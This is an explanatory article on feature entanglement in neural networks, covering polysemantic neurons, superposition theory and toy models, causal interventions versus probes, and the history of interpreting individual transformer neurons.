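# Feature entanglement in neural networks and how to find the features that cause an output

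## Neurons, features and what it means to cause an output

Feature entanglement refers to several ways in which a neural network mixes the properties it represents, making them hard to tell apart by inspecting the network's internal numbers. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable weights. Training sets the weights, and nobody writes down what the resulting parts are for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies networks from the inside, try to work this out afterwards.

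Much of that work tries to explain particular outputs. Suppose a chatbot refuses a request that mentions a poison. The refusal may have come from an internal representation of danger, or from something more superficial, such as the presence of a chemical name. Danger and chemical names often occur together, so both will show up in the network's activity on many of the requests it refuses. A property can therefore be easy to detect in the network and well described without having affected the output.

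### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 of them in OLMo-7B, an open model). Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP block, which works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, and researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer $\ell$ does this to the stream $h$:

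$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The final vector is therefore the initial vector plus everything the blocks added. (The equations leave out a normalisation step, which for a fixed input does little more than rescale the contributions.) The model then takes the dot product of the final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each product is a token's logit, its score as the next token. Another function turns these scores into probabilities. Adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7.

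The hidden units of an MLP block are its neurons. On a given input, each neuron computes one number, called its activation. The list of numbers that a larger part of the network computes is also called an activation. The neuron then multiplies its fixed output vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. For this reason, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, treat neurons as ready-made steering vectors that the context switches on. If a neuron's output vector has a dot product of 0.5 with the stored vector for "Paris", an activation of 4 directly raises the logit of "Paris" by 2, and an activation of −4 lowers it by 2. Later layers also read the changed residual stream, and their outputs may strengthen or cancel this direct effect.

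Negative activations matter more than they used to. The original transformer passed each neuron's input through a function that replaced negative numbers with zero. Most recent models use gated neurons instead, and Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, write the vector that one such neuron adds as

$$\mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out}}$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream as the neuron receives it, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$ are two weight vectors that read from it, and $w_{\text{out}}$ is the fixed output vector. The function $\mathrm{Swish}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$ is near zero when $z$ is strongly negative and near $z$ when $z$ is strongly positive, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can have either sign, so when the gate is open, the same neuron can add its output vector in some contexts and subtract it in others.

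Researchers have begun to call each sign of a neuron's activation a pole, as inneratom-ai (2026) defines it in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata counts neurons' jobs separately for each pole. This makes sense because Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B exert most of their influence at both extremes, above the 97th percentile of activation and below the 3rd. Which pole is called positive is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ together leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*.

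Even a single pole can cover different circumstances. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and examined a last-layer neuron whose output vector nearly matches the word "again". In 67.7% of cases the gate was open and the second factor was negative, so the neuron lowered the score for "again". In the strongest of these cases, the next word was usually another adverb, such as "meanwhile" or "instead". In another 17.34% both factors were negative, so their product was positive. The strongest of these cases occurred where "again" was a good continuation, such as after "once". A list of the neuron's largest positive activations would have shown neither pattern, because it would have been filled with cases where both factors were positive, and those followed no obvious pattern.

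### What people mean by a feature

"Feature" is harder to define than "neuron" because writers use it for different things. Some mean a human concept, such as the colour red, and look for where the network represents it. Others mean a direction in the space of activations, or a latent, which is one unit of a learned dictionary such as a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct activations from a few of the dictionary's many entries. Sometimes "feature" means a variable that the network computes with, whether or not anyone has a name for it.

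The concepts people look for in a network can be very different from the features it uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes reverse engineering, which splits a network into components and then works out what each one does, from concept-based interpretability, which starts with a concept and searches for components that match. The second approach can find only what someone thought to look for. The review gives the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. The network used a method built on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect, so a search for a "carry the one" feature, based on how people add, would have missed it.

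Definitions of a feature differ in what they require. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as a subspace of the activations and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question. Barez and colleagues require a geometric structure whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. A direction that the network never uses is a feature under the first definition but not the second, so the strength of the claim "we found the refusal feature" depends on the definition. For questions about causes, it helps to distinguish a feature from an estimate of it. Here, a feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, whether or not anyone has found it. Its feature direction is the vector that represents it, if there is one. A latent is an estimate of a feature, and may be a poor one.

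There is also no agreed way to count features. Tigges and colleagues note that whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what a researcher accepts as a single concept. Cammarata gives the example of closely related idioms in two languages, which one researcher will count as one concept and another as two.

The phrase "if some vector does" hides a substantial assumption, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. In the strong form that Barez and colleagues set out, every concept is best represented by a direction, and an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of such directions:

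$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its strength on input $x$. The dot product of $\phi_i$ with $h(x)$ then gives an approximate reading of that strength. The weak form holds only that some concepts work this way. Simple linear classifiers and single-direction edits succeed often enough to support the weak form; against the strong form stand representations that combine nonlinearly or spread over several interacting subspaces. Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings and no universal law.

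A feature that needs more than one dimension does not necessarily refute the linear representation hypothesis. In a July 2024 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability researchers separate the idea that each feature occupies a single dimension from the idea that features are linear, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A network might represent the day of the week as a position on a circle, which needs two dimensions, and most existing methods could adapt to that with little change. Those methods would have a much more serious problem if addition and scaling failed.

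### Three things that "entanglement" can mean

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds or contributes to several seemingly unrelated concepts, and monosemantic if it does so for only one. Two feature directions overlap if they are not at right angles to each other. Two features are co-active on an input if both are active on it. Polysemanticity, overlap and co-activity can each occur without the others, though people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

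Suppose a layer has just two neurons and represents two features, chess and tax law, which never appear in the same text. Chess is the activation pattern (1, 1) and tax law is the pattern (1, −1). The first neuron fires for both topics, so it is polysemantic. But the dot product of the two patterns is zero, so a reader who knows the two directions can recover each feature without error. The neuron is polysemantic only because the features do not line up with individual neurons. A polysemantic neuron is therefore not by itself proof of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

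Now give each topic a neuron of its own, firing for that topic and nothing else, but let the two output vectors, each of length 1, have a dot product of 0.5. Both neurons are monosemantic, and the topics still never occur together. In the residual stream, however, the directions overlap. On a tax text where the tax feature has strength 2, the reading along the chess direction is 1, although there is no chess in the text. In general, for directions of length 1, the reading is

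$$\phi_i \cdot h = \alpha_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_j\,(\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)$$

and the sum on the right is interference, the error that other active features bring in. One might object that the individual coordinates of the residual stream now respond to both topics. They do, but no operation in the network singles those coordinates out, whereas an MLP block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that real transformers look something like this case, with nearly perpendicular directions packed into the residual stream and no such packing among the MLP neurons, partly because interference everywhere would produce too much noise. That is an argument about what to expect in well-trained models, and its author offers it as a current belief.

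Features can also be entangled through co-activation alone. Suppose a network has one neuron dedicated to "this is Python code" and another to "these lines are indented", with perpendicular output vectors. The network represents the two features separately, but they are active together on almost every program it reads. This entanglement comes from the data, so a different choice of axes would not remove it, as it would for chess and tax law in the two-neuron layer. Disentangling Python and indentation requires inputs on which the two features differ, or a way to change one without changing the other.

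### Active, decodable, used

A feature is active on an input when its strength there is appreciably different from zero. It is decodable when someone can predict it from the network's activations, typically by training a small classifier called a probe. It is used when the output depends on it. A feature can be decodable without being used, since probes detect correlations rather than causal variables, as Sharkey and colleagues write in a section heading.

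The test for use is an intervention: set the feature's value by hand, let the rest of the network run on from there, and compare the output with what it was before. For a feature $f$, a chosen value $v$ and an output $y$ such as a logit, the causal effect on input $x$ is

$$y_{f \leftarrow v}(x) - y(x)$$

The edit leaves everything upstream unchanged, and the network recomputes everything downstream. Networks are convenient for this kind of experiment because one can run them on the same input with and without the edit. The effect depends on the value $v$, the output measured and the inputs tried. Switching on a feature that is inactive on some input may have a large effect, but that would not make the feature the cause of the network's original output.

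Joshi and colleagues use refusal to show what each kind of evidence supports. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may not produce it, because an earlier layer might represent something else that affects both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but we can't yet conclude that we have found *the* refusal mechanism or predict what will happen with a new kind of attack. If we show that a certain edit would have turned compliance into refusal on a single prompt, the finding holds for that run of the network, and extending it to other prompts requires further assumptions about how the network works.

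A feature can correlate strongly with an output even if the model doesn't use it to compute that output. For example, suppose two features, A and B, each take the value 0 or 1, and the logit of some token is 3A + 0B. Among 40 inputs, 20 have neither feature, 19 have both, and one has only A.

| Number of inputs | A | B | Logit | Logit with A set to 0 | Logit with B set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
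| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A has a correlation of 1 with the logit, and B has a correlation of 0.95, which would look like a discovery in most data from real networks. But removing B changes nothing on any input, while removing A takes the logit from 3 to 0 on every input where A is active.

B is also highly decodable. A probe that reads only A and predicts B whenever A is present will be right on 39 of the 40 inputs, even if the network doesn't represent B.

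With these 40 inputs and no noise, fitting the logit to A and B together can replace an intervention, but only because A appears alone on one input. Without that input, A and B would be identical throughout the record, and 3A, 3B and 1.5A + 1.5B would all fit perfectly. With that input but some random noise in the logit, the estimated weight on A has 10.5 times the variance it would have if A and B were uncorrelated. More data of the same kind reduces the error slowly, whereas setting B to zero once, on an input where both are active, shows directly that B has no effect on the logit there.

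This example is an easy case for interventions in one respect, because A and B have separate roles. If the logit were instead three times the larger of A and B, removing either one alone would change nothing on the 19 shared inputs, but removing both would lower the logit by 3.

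## Why networks may store features in overlapping directions

A layer with 4,096 dimensions can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. If a language model represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and a reading of one feature will also pick up others. How often the features occur together largely determines whether a network does better by accepting this interference or by leaving features out.

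### Two features on a line, three in a plane

A later neuron, or a researcher, need not read feature $i$ along its own direction $\phi_i$. If the activation is $h = \sum_j \alpha_j \phi_j$, its dot product with any reading vector $v_i$ is

$$v_i \cdot h = \alpha_i\,(v_i \cdot \phi_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_j\,(v_i \cdot \phi_j)$$

The first term is the signal, and the sum is again interference. Feature $j$ adds interference only if it is active and its direction overlaps with $v_i$. A reading vector perpendicular to $\phi_j$ would remove that feature's interference. But in $m$ dimensions, a vector can be perpendicular to at most $m-1$ independent directions, so with enough features some interference remains.

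The smallest example has one dimension and two features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, let each feature be 0 or 1 and make each active independently with probability $p$. The first feature has direction +1 and the second −1, so $h = \alpha_1 - \alpha_2$. A decoder can use a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and take $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ as its estimate of the first feature and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ as its estimate of the second. Both estimates are exact unless both features are active. In that case they cancel, $h$ is 0, and the decoder returns 0 for both. This happens with probability $p^2$, and each feature has variance $p(1-p)$, so the unexplained share of the variance is

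$$\frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

or about 1% when $p = 0.01$.

A linear decoder does far worse. To recover the first feature, it would have to return 0 at $h=-1$, 0 at $h=0$ and 1 at $h=1$, but no straight line passes through those three points. The best line leaves half of the first feature's variance unexplained, no matter how small $p$ is, because half the variance of $h$ comes from the other feature. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

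The alternative is to store the first feature perfectly and always return 0 for the second. The total expected squared error is then $p$, against $2p^2$ for the shared dimension, so sharing wins whenever $p$ is below one half. (A fairer baseline guesses the dropped feature's average, which moves the break-even point to one third.)

Three features fit into a plane in a similar way, with their directions 120 degrees apart and a dot product of −0.5 between any two of them. The table shows the readings along the three directions before and after a ReLU.

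| Strengths of the three features | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the decoder makes no error. When two are active, each lowers the decoder's reading of the other, and a feature less than half as strong as its partner is read as zero. The activation still lies between the two active directions, so a decoder that identified the pair could recover both strengths exactly by solving two equations. When all three features are equally active, the activation is the same as when none are, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

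If each of these features were active independently on 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature would have more than one, so the overlap would rarely cause errors. If two of them always appeared together, their readings would be wrong whenever they were active. The features for Python code and indented lines would be a bad pair to place in opposite directions because they are active together on almost every program.

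### What small trained networks store

These arrangements are possible, but that does not mean training will find them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that it can, using networks small enough to inspect completely. They generated lists $x$ of $n$ features, each of which was zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed each list into $m$ numbers and tried to rebuild it:

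$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $b$ is a list of learned offsets. Training minimised $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance the researchers assigned to feature $i$. Because they had made up the features, they could check which ones the network stored and the angles between their directions.

One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all the features were always active, the network stored the five most important at right angles and dropped the other fifteen. A network without the ReLU does the same however rarely the features are active. As the features became rarer, the network with the ReLU stored more than five, at first by placing less important features in opposite directions. The most important features kept their own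 dimensions the longest.

This pattern follows from the loss. When features are rare, most inputs with any active features have only one. On those inputs, negative interference doesn't increase the loss because the ReLU sets it to zero. A slightly negative offset can also remove small positive interference. The offset shrinks the active feature's reading as well, but the network can compensate with longer direction vectors.

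Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent two features in one dimension to see where one strategy gives way to another. They varied the second feature's importance and how often the features were active. The networks ignored the second feature, stored both features in the dimension, or stored only the second, with sharp boundaries between these outcomes. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved a version without offsets and found another outcome: when both features are frequent and important, they can end up pointing the same way, with weights of about 0.71 each, so the network cannot separate them even though they are uncorrelated. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research replicated the original diagrams but got quite different ones with other activation functions.

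The paper describes an "order of preferences" for how a network stores features that occur together. If there is enough room, the network places them at right angles. With less room, it places them close together, so that each increases the value read for the other. With still less, it stores only their sum. Features that never occur together tend to end up in opposite directions, as in the one-dimensional example.

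When a network stores only the sum of two features' strengths, it is hard to tell which feature caused an output. Strengths of 1 and 0 produce the same activation as strengths of 0 and 1, so no later layer that reads only this activation could have used one feature rather than the other. A better analysis method would not help, because the distinction is lost at that point in the network.

### How much width a layer needs

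For larger networks, a lower bound on overlap does not depend on what training finds. Take $n$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, with $n > m$, and write all their dot products in an $n \times n$ table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues of the table sum to $n$, and at most $m$ of them are nonzero. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the total is spread evenly over all $m$. That minimum is $n^2/m$. Subtracting the $n$ ones on the diagonal gives

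$$\sum_{i \neq j} (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{n(n-m)}{m}$$

The three directions at 120 degrees meet this bound exactly: six ordered pairs, each with a squared overlap of 0.25, add up to 1.5.

In high dimensions, many features can be stored with little overlap. With 40,960 features in 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap can be as small as 0.015, and with ten million features it can be as small as about 0.016. The number of features active at once matters much more. If 100 other features are active at strength 1 and their errors have random signs, they change the reading of a feature by about 0.15. If 1,000 are active, the change is about 0.47, nearly half the size of the signal.

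Errors do not always have random signs, so theorists also look for a guarantee that covers every combination of $k$ active features. If no overlap exceeds $\mu$ and no strength exceeds 1, the interference is at most about $k\mu$. To keep this below a tolerance $\varepsilon$, $\mu$ must be at most about $\varepsilon/k$. When features far outnumber the $m$ dimensions, some overlap must be at least roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$, so this method of guaranteeing accuracy needs a width of about $k^2/\varepsilon^2$.

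A better linear decoder cannot improve on this by much. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 theorem by Garg and colleagues that the required width grows nearly as $k^2$ even when the designer chooses the directions and the decoder together, provided $k$ is at most on the order of $\log n$. A sparse decoder, which searches for a small set of active features that would explain the activation, can work with a width of about $k \log(n/k)$ if the directions are suitable. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the width a linear decoder needs but only about doubles the width for a sparse decoder.

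An MLP neuron is more powerful than a linear decoder but less powerful than a sparse decoder, because it applies a nonlinear function to a dot product but does not search through combinations of features. The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder has a similar form, so both the network and a researcher using the autoencoder may miss features that a slower search could recover.

### Computing with features that share neurons

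A network has to compute new features from old ones, so storage alone would be of little use. Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network can do this with overlapping features by training one with a hidden layer of 40 ReLU neurons to output the absolute value of each of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so 40 neurons would handle only 20 features. The network used each neuron for a single feature when features were frequent, but when they were rare, it shared neurons between features and handled more than 20.

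One arrangement shows how two features can share a neuron. The neuron receives feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −0.5, and contributes to their respective outputs with weights 0.5 and 2. If A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which adds the correct value of 1 to A's output but also adds 4 to B's, which should be zero. If B is −1, the neuron adds the correct value of 1 to B's output and only 0.25 to A's. The interference is therefore mostly from A to B's output. A second neuron corrects it by pushing B's output below zero whenever A would disturb it, and the final ReLU turns the negative number into zero.

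A network needs more width to compute features than to store them, at least when it must be able to perform any task from a large family. Shi and colleagues take the argument for this from a 2024 paper by Adler and Shavit. Suppose a network must compute $n'$ logical ANDs, each true when two particular input features are both active, and output them in whatever order its designer specifies. There are $n'!$ possible orders, so the weights must contain about $n' \log n'$ bits to specify one. A network with a fixed number of layers of width $m$ has on the order of $m^2$ weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, $m$ must be at least about $\sqrt{n' \log n'}$. Storing the same $n'$ features takes a width of only about $\log n'$ if only a few are active at a time. For a million features, ignoring constant factors, computing them takes about 4,500 dimensions and storing them takes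 about 20. The bound does not apply to a network built for one particular function, because that function may be computable with less width.

Hänni and colleagues (2024) found a shortcut for computing the AND of every pair of inputs. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs and subtracts 1, so it fires only if at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons connected to both inputs in a pair gives the AND of that pair. When each of the $n$ inputs has its own dimension, the width needed grows only as a power of $\log n$. However, Shi and colleagues note that the power is the eighth, which gives a width of about 25 billion for a million inputs, before constant factors.

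The same work shows that suitable random MLPs already make all the pairwise ANDs readable by a linear map. A probe that finds "Python and indented" in a layer may therefore have found something that is readable by chance and that the network never uses.

Evidence that training finds such solutions is mixed. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Its loss was lower than if it had computed 50 perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to be computing in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an unintended effect of the set-up. The network's fixed embedding mixed the features slightly, so the task was actually to produce $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$ for some mixing matrix $M$. The advantage disappeared when they removed $M$.

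Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained on the clean task and changed the loss, as Shi and colleagues describe. Under squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the others. When they raised errors to the fourth power, which heavily penalizes ignoring any feature completely, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron handled 10 to 12 features. Copying one feature's activation pattern onto the neurons of another moved the output to the second feature in every pair they tested. So gradient descent can find shared computation, but here it did so only under an unusual loss. Language models are trained on the log-probability of the next token, and neither version of the experiment shows whether that loss favors shared computation.

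### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can respond to several concepts even when the layer has enough room to represent each one separately. In the chess and tax law example, two perpendicular directions fell between the neuron axes. A rotation can do this to any number of features without changing the dot products between them. Because an MLP block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, training often favors features that line up with neurons. This effect can be weak, however, and some computations favor neurons that mix features. For example, a network can multiply two quantities by computing the squares of their sum and difference, and the neurons that do this respond to both quantities, even with only two quantities to represent.

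Features can also overlap because of a network's random starting weights. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, studied this in networks with at least as many neurons as features. Two features may by chance start out most strongly tied to the same neuron. Training might otherwise separate them, but a penalty in the loss or noise can favour sparse activity, which concentrates each feature on few neurons and so can keep the two together. If they use the neuron with opposite signs and are rarely active together, the ReLU removes most of the interference, as in the one-dimensional example, so separating them would reduce the loss very little.

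Extra neurons make it less likely that two features will land on the same neuron by chance, but do not rule it out. If 100 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, we would expect about five pairs to share a neuron. These features would overlap even though the network had enough dimensions to separate them. Retraining the network from different starting weights should also change which features are paired. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, correlations in the data strongly influenced which features shared dimensions, so some of the same groupings should recur. Cammarata instead attributes the well-known polysemantic neurons in early image models to problems with the architecture and weak interpretability tools.

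### Is the crowding in the stream, the neurons or both?

Linsefors claims that well-trained networks close to full capacity store features in superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The claim is limited to such networks because a network with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything. The argument is based on the greater need for compression in the stream, the noise that superposition everywhere would cause, the resources needed to correct that noise, and a count of the parts that one method finds in MLP layers.

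There is a fairly strong case that features are crowded in the residual stream. Every layer reads from and writes to the same few thousand dimensions. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons Gemma 3 models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The number grows from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. That many output vectors cannot all be perpendicular in a stream of this size. Several neurons may write the same feature, so these are not counts of features, but they make a shortage of dimensions plausible. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies the unwanted connections that such a shortage can create in a trained transformer.

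The noise argument is harder to settle. If features shared both directions in the residual stream and neurons, each layer would introduce errors twice and pass them on. Hänni and colleagues designed deep circuits that control these errors by following each layer of computation with a layer of correction, which doubles the depth. Linsefors thinks such correction is probably not worthwhile, but trained networks may do some of it anyway. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, an interim research report, examines regions where small changes to an activation have little effect on later layers, and suggests error correction as a possible explanation. However, the errors could come from overlap in the residual stream, which Linsefors already accepts.

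VPD, a method that splits a network's weights into subcomponents, finds fewer active subcomponents in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If there were superposition among neurons, we would expect more subcomponents than neurons. But the count may be too low, because VPD could have missed some subcomponents or merged several into one.

A more direct test is to compare neurons with learned dictionaries. If each neuron combined many features, an explanation in terms of dictionary latents should need far fewer parts than one in terms of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. This favours Linsefors's view, although the dictionaries might be poor estimates of the features, in which case the comparison is weak evidence.

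Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This also seems to support the same side, but it is weaker evidence because superposition predicts much the same result. Features can share a neuron with little interference only if they are rarely active together. In the one-dimensional example with $p = 0.01$, both features are active in about half a percent of the cases where either is.

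Linsefors discusses at most length the objection that facts seem to far outnumber neurons. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, cite evidence that language models store $F$ facts in roughly $F \log F$ parameters, close to the theoretical optimum, and construct MLPs that achieve this rate without training. An MLP block with 16,384 neurons and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions has about 134 million weights. Ignoring constant factors, that is enough for about six million facts, or several hundred per neuron.

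Facts must therefore share neurons, but a fact is not a feature. "The capital of France is Paris" links one pattern to another, and the network can store millions of such links among a much smaller number of features, just as a few thousand words can make millions of sentences. So we cannot tell from the number of facts a model stores whether it has more features than neurons.

The claim about the residual stream is better supported than the claim about MLP neurons, which remains open. Some of the recent evidence for readable neurons comes from Tigges and colleagues' study of a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some blocks of its neurons on each token. Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that such models would have less superposition, because extra neurons add little computation when they are not in use. Readable neurons in that model would be compatible with neurons that each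 respond to several features in models that run every neuron on every token.

### From toy models to language models

Researchers at several other organisations reproduced the main results of *Toy Models of Superposition*, so there is little doubt about how the toy networks behave. Elhage and colleagues were much less sure which results would hold in other networks. They expected superposition to generalise, but thought that the triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra formed by the features might be partly a peculiarity of the set-up.

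If features point in roughly random directions in a network of width $m$, their average squared overlap is $1/m$. Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that the loss should then fall in proportion to $1/m$ as the network gets wider. This prediction has held up reasonably well in real models. Shi and colleagues report that a fit to open language models gave an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. But other mechanisms could produce a similar curve, and the comparison treated each token as a feature, so it provides little evidence about more abstract features.

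Researchers also have a complete list of a toy network's features because they wrote it. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so the $n$ in the bounds above is unknown, as are the correlations that determine which overlaps cause large errors. In addition, training penalizes a toy network for every feature it fails to reconstruct, whereas a language model can discard anything that does not help it predict text.

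The toy models also assume that features add together and that scaling a feature's vector makes the feature stronger. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third. Interference between overlapping directions cannot explain the first result, because only the length of a single vector changes. Vectors optimised to have such effects may be unlike anything the model produces by itself, but doubling a vector evidently need not double the strength of a feature in its effect on later layers.

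## What makes a single neuron fire

We can't work out from theory alone how much the neurons of a particular model mix unrelated features. For most of the field's history, researchers have tried to find out by running the network on a large collection of text or images, recording which inputs activate a neuron, and looking for what those inputs have in common.

### Describing a neuron by its inputs

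Researchers usually start by collecting a neuron's top-activating examples. They run the model over a corpus, record the neuron's activation on every token, and keep perhaps twenty passages with the highest values. With an image model, they can also start from random pixels and adjust them step by step until the activation stops rising. The result is a synthetic image of what strongly activates the neuron.

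A person can then read the examples, decide what they share, and rate how well a single idea covers them all, but a large language model has over a million neurons. In 2023, a team at OpenAI automated this work. *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (DeepTech, 2026) recounts that GPT-4 used records of when neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 fired to write a description of each neuron. The team then tested how well the descriptions predicted activations. In tests of this kind, a model predicts the neuron's activation on each token from the description alone, and the score measures how closely the predictions match the real values.

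A description can score high even if it misses most of the tokens on which a neuron fires. Suppose that in 1,000 tokens a neuron has an activation of 10 on five tokens about ships, 2 on fifty tokens about something else, and 0 on the rest. Guesses based on the description "ships" would be 10 on the five ship tokens and 0 everywhere else. These guesses have a correlation of 0.85 with the actual activations, although the description accounts for only 5 of the 55 tokens on which the neuron fires.

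Newer tests use a description of a neuron to predict how it will respond to text it has not yet been shown. In a procedure that DeepTech describes, one AI agent studies a neuron and writes a description. A second agent, with no access to the neuron's weights or recorded activations, uses the description to write text that should activate it. Some of these passages produced higher activations than anything researchers had found in a corpus of more than ten billion tokens. In a test on 200 randomly chosen neurons, among the descriptions that could be evaluated, 76% of the passages written to activate a neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the passages written to be close in meaning but outside the description. Tigges and colleagues also include a test of this kind in their study of neurons.

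This test is an improvement because a description vague enough to fit any list of examples would fail it. The 11% still matters if near-misses are common. If ordinary text contained ten near-misses for every true case, fewer than half of the neuron's strong activations would be on inputs that match the description. Also, an agent that writes text from a description can only test the functions included in that description.

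### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The early results discouraged many of the researchers who obtained them. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known example, a neuron in the 2014 image classifier InceptionV1 that responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed no easier to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. On the paper's rubric for rating neurons, which went up to 14, the median neuron scored 0. Cammarata explains that this score meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. In the OpenAI project, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure used.

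In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) started from a feature and searched for neurons that track it. They trained probes that used at most $k$ neurons to predict whether the feature was present. If a probe with $k = 1$ does well, a single neuron carries most of the information needed. They tested more than 100 features, including the language of a text, parts of speech and the occupations of people it mentions, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

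What made a neuron fire depended on its layer. Many neurons in early layers responded to large collections of unrelated word sequences, and the model seemed to identify a phrase such as "social security" by a combination of them. If one neuron fires for that phrase and a hundred others, and a second fires for it and a different hundred, then both firing together narrows down which phrase is present. Statistics of the weights suggested that features shared neurons much more heavily in the first quarter of the MLP layers than in the rest. Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to respond to one broad property of the context, such as being Python code. The researchers wrote "seemingly" because they thought it was not yet possible to show conclusively that a neuron has only one meaning.

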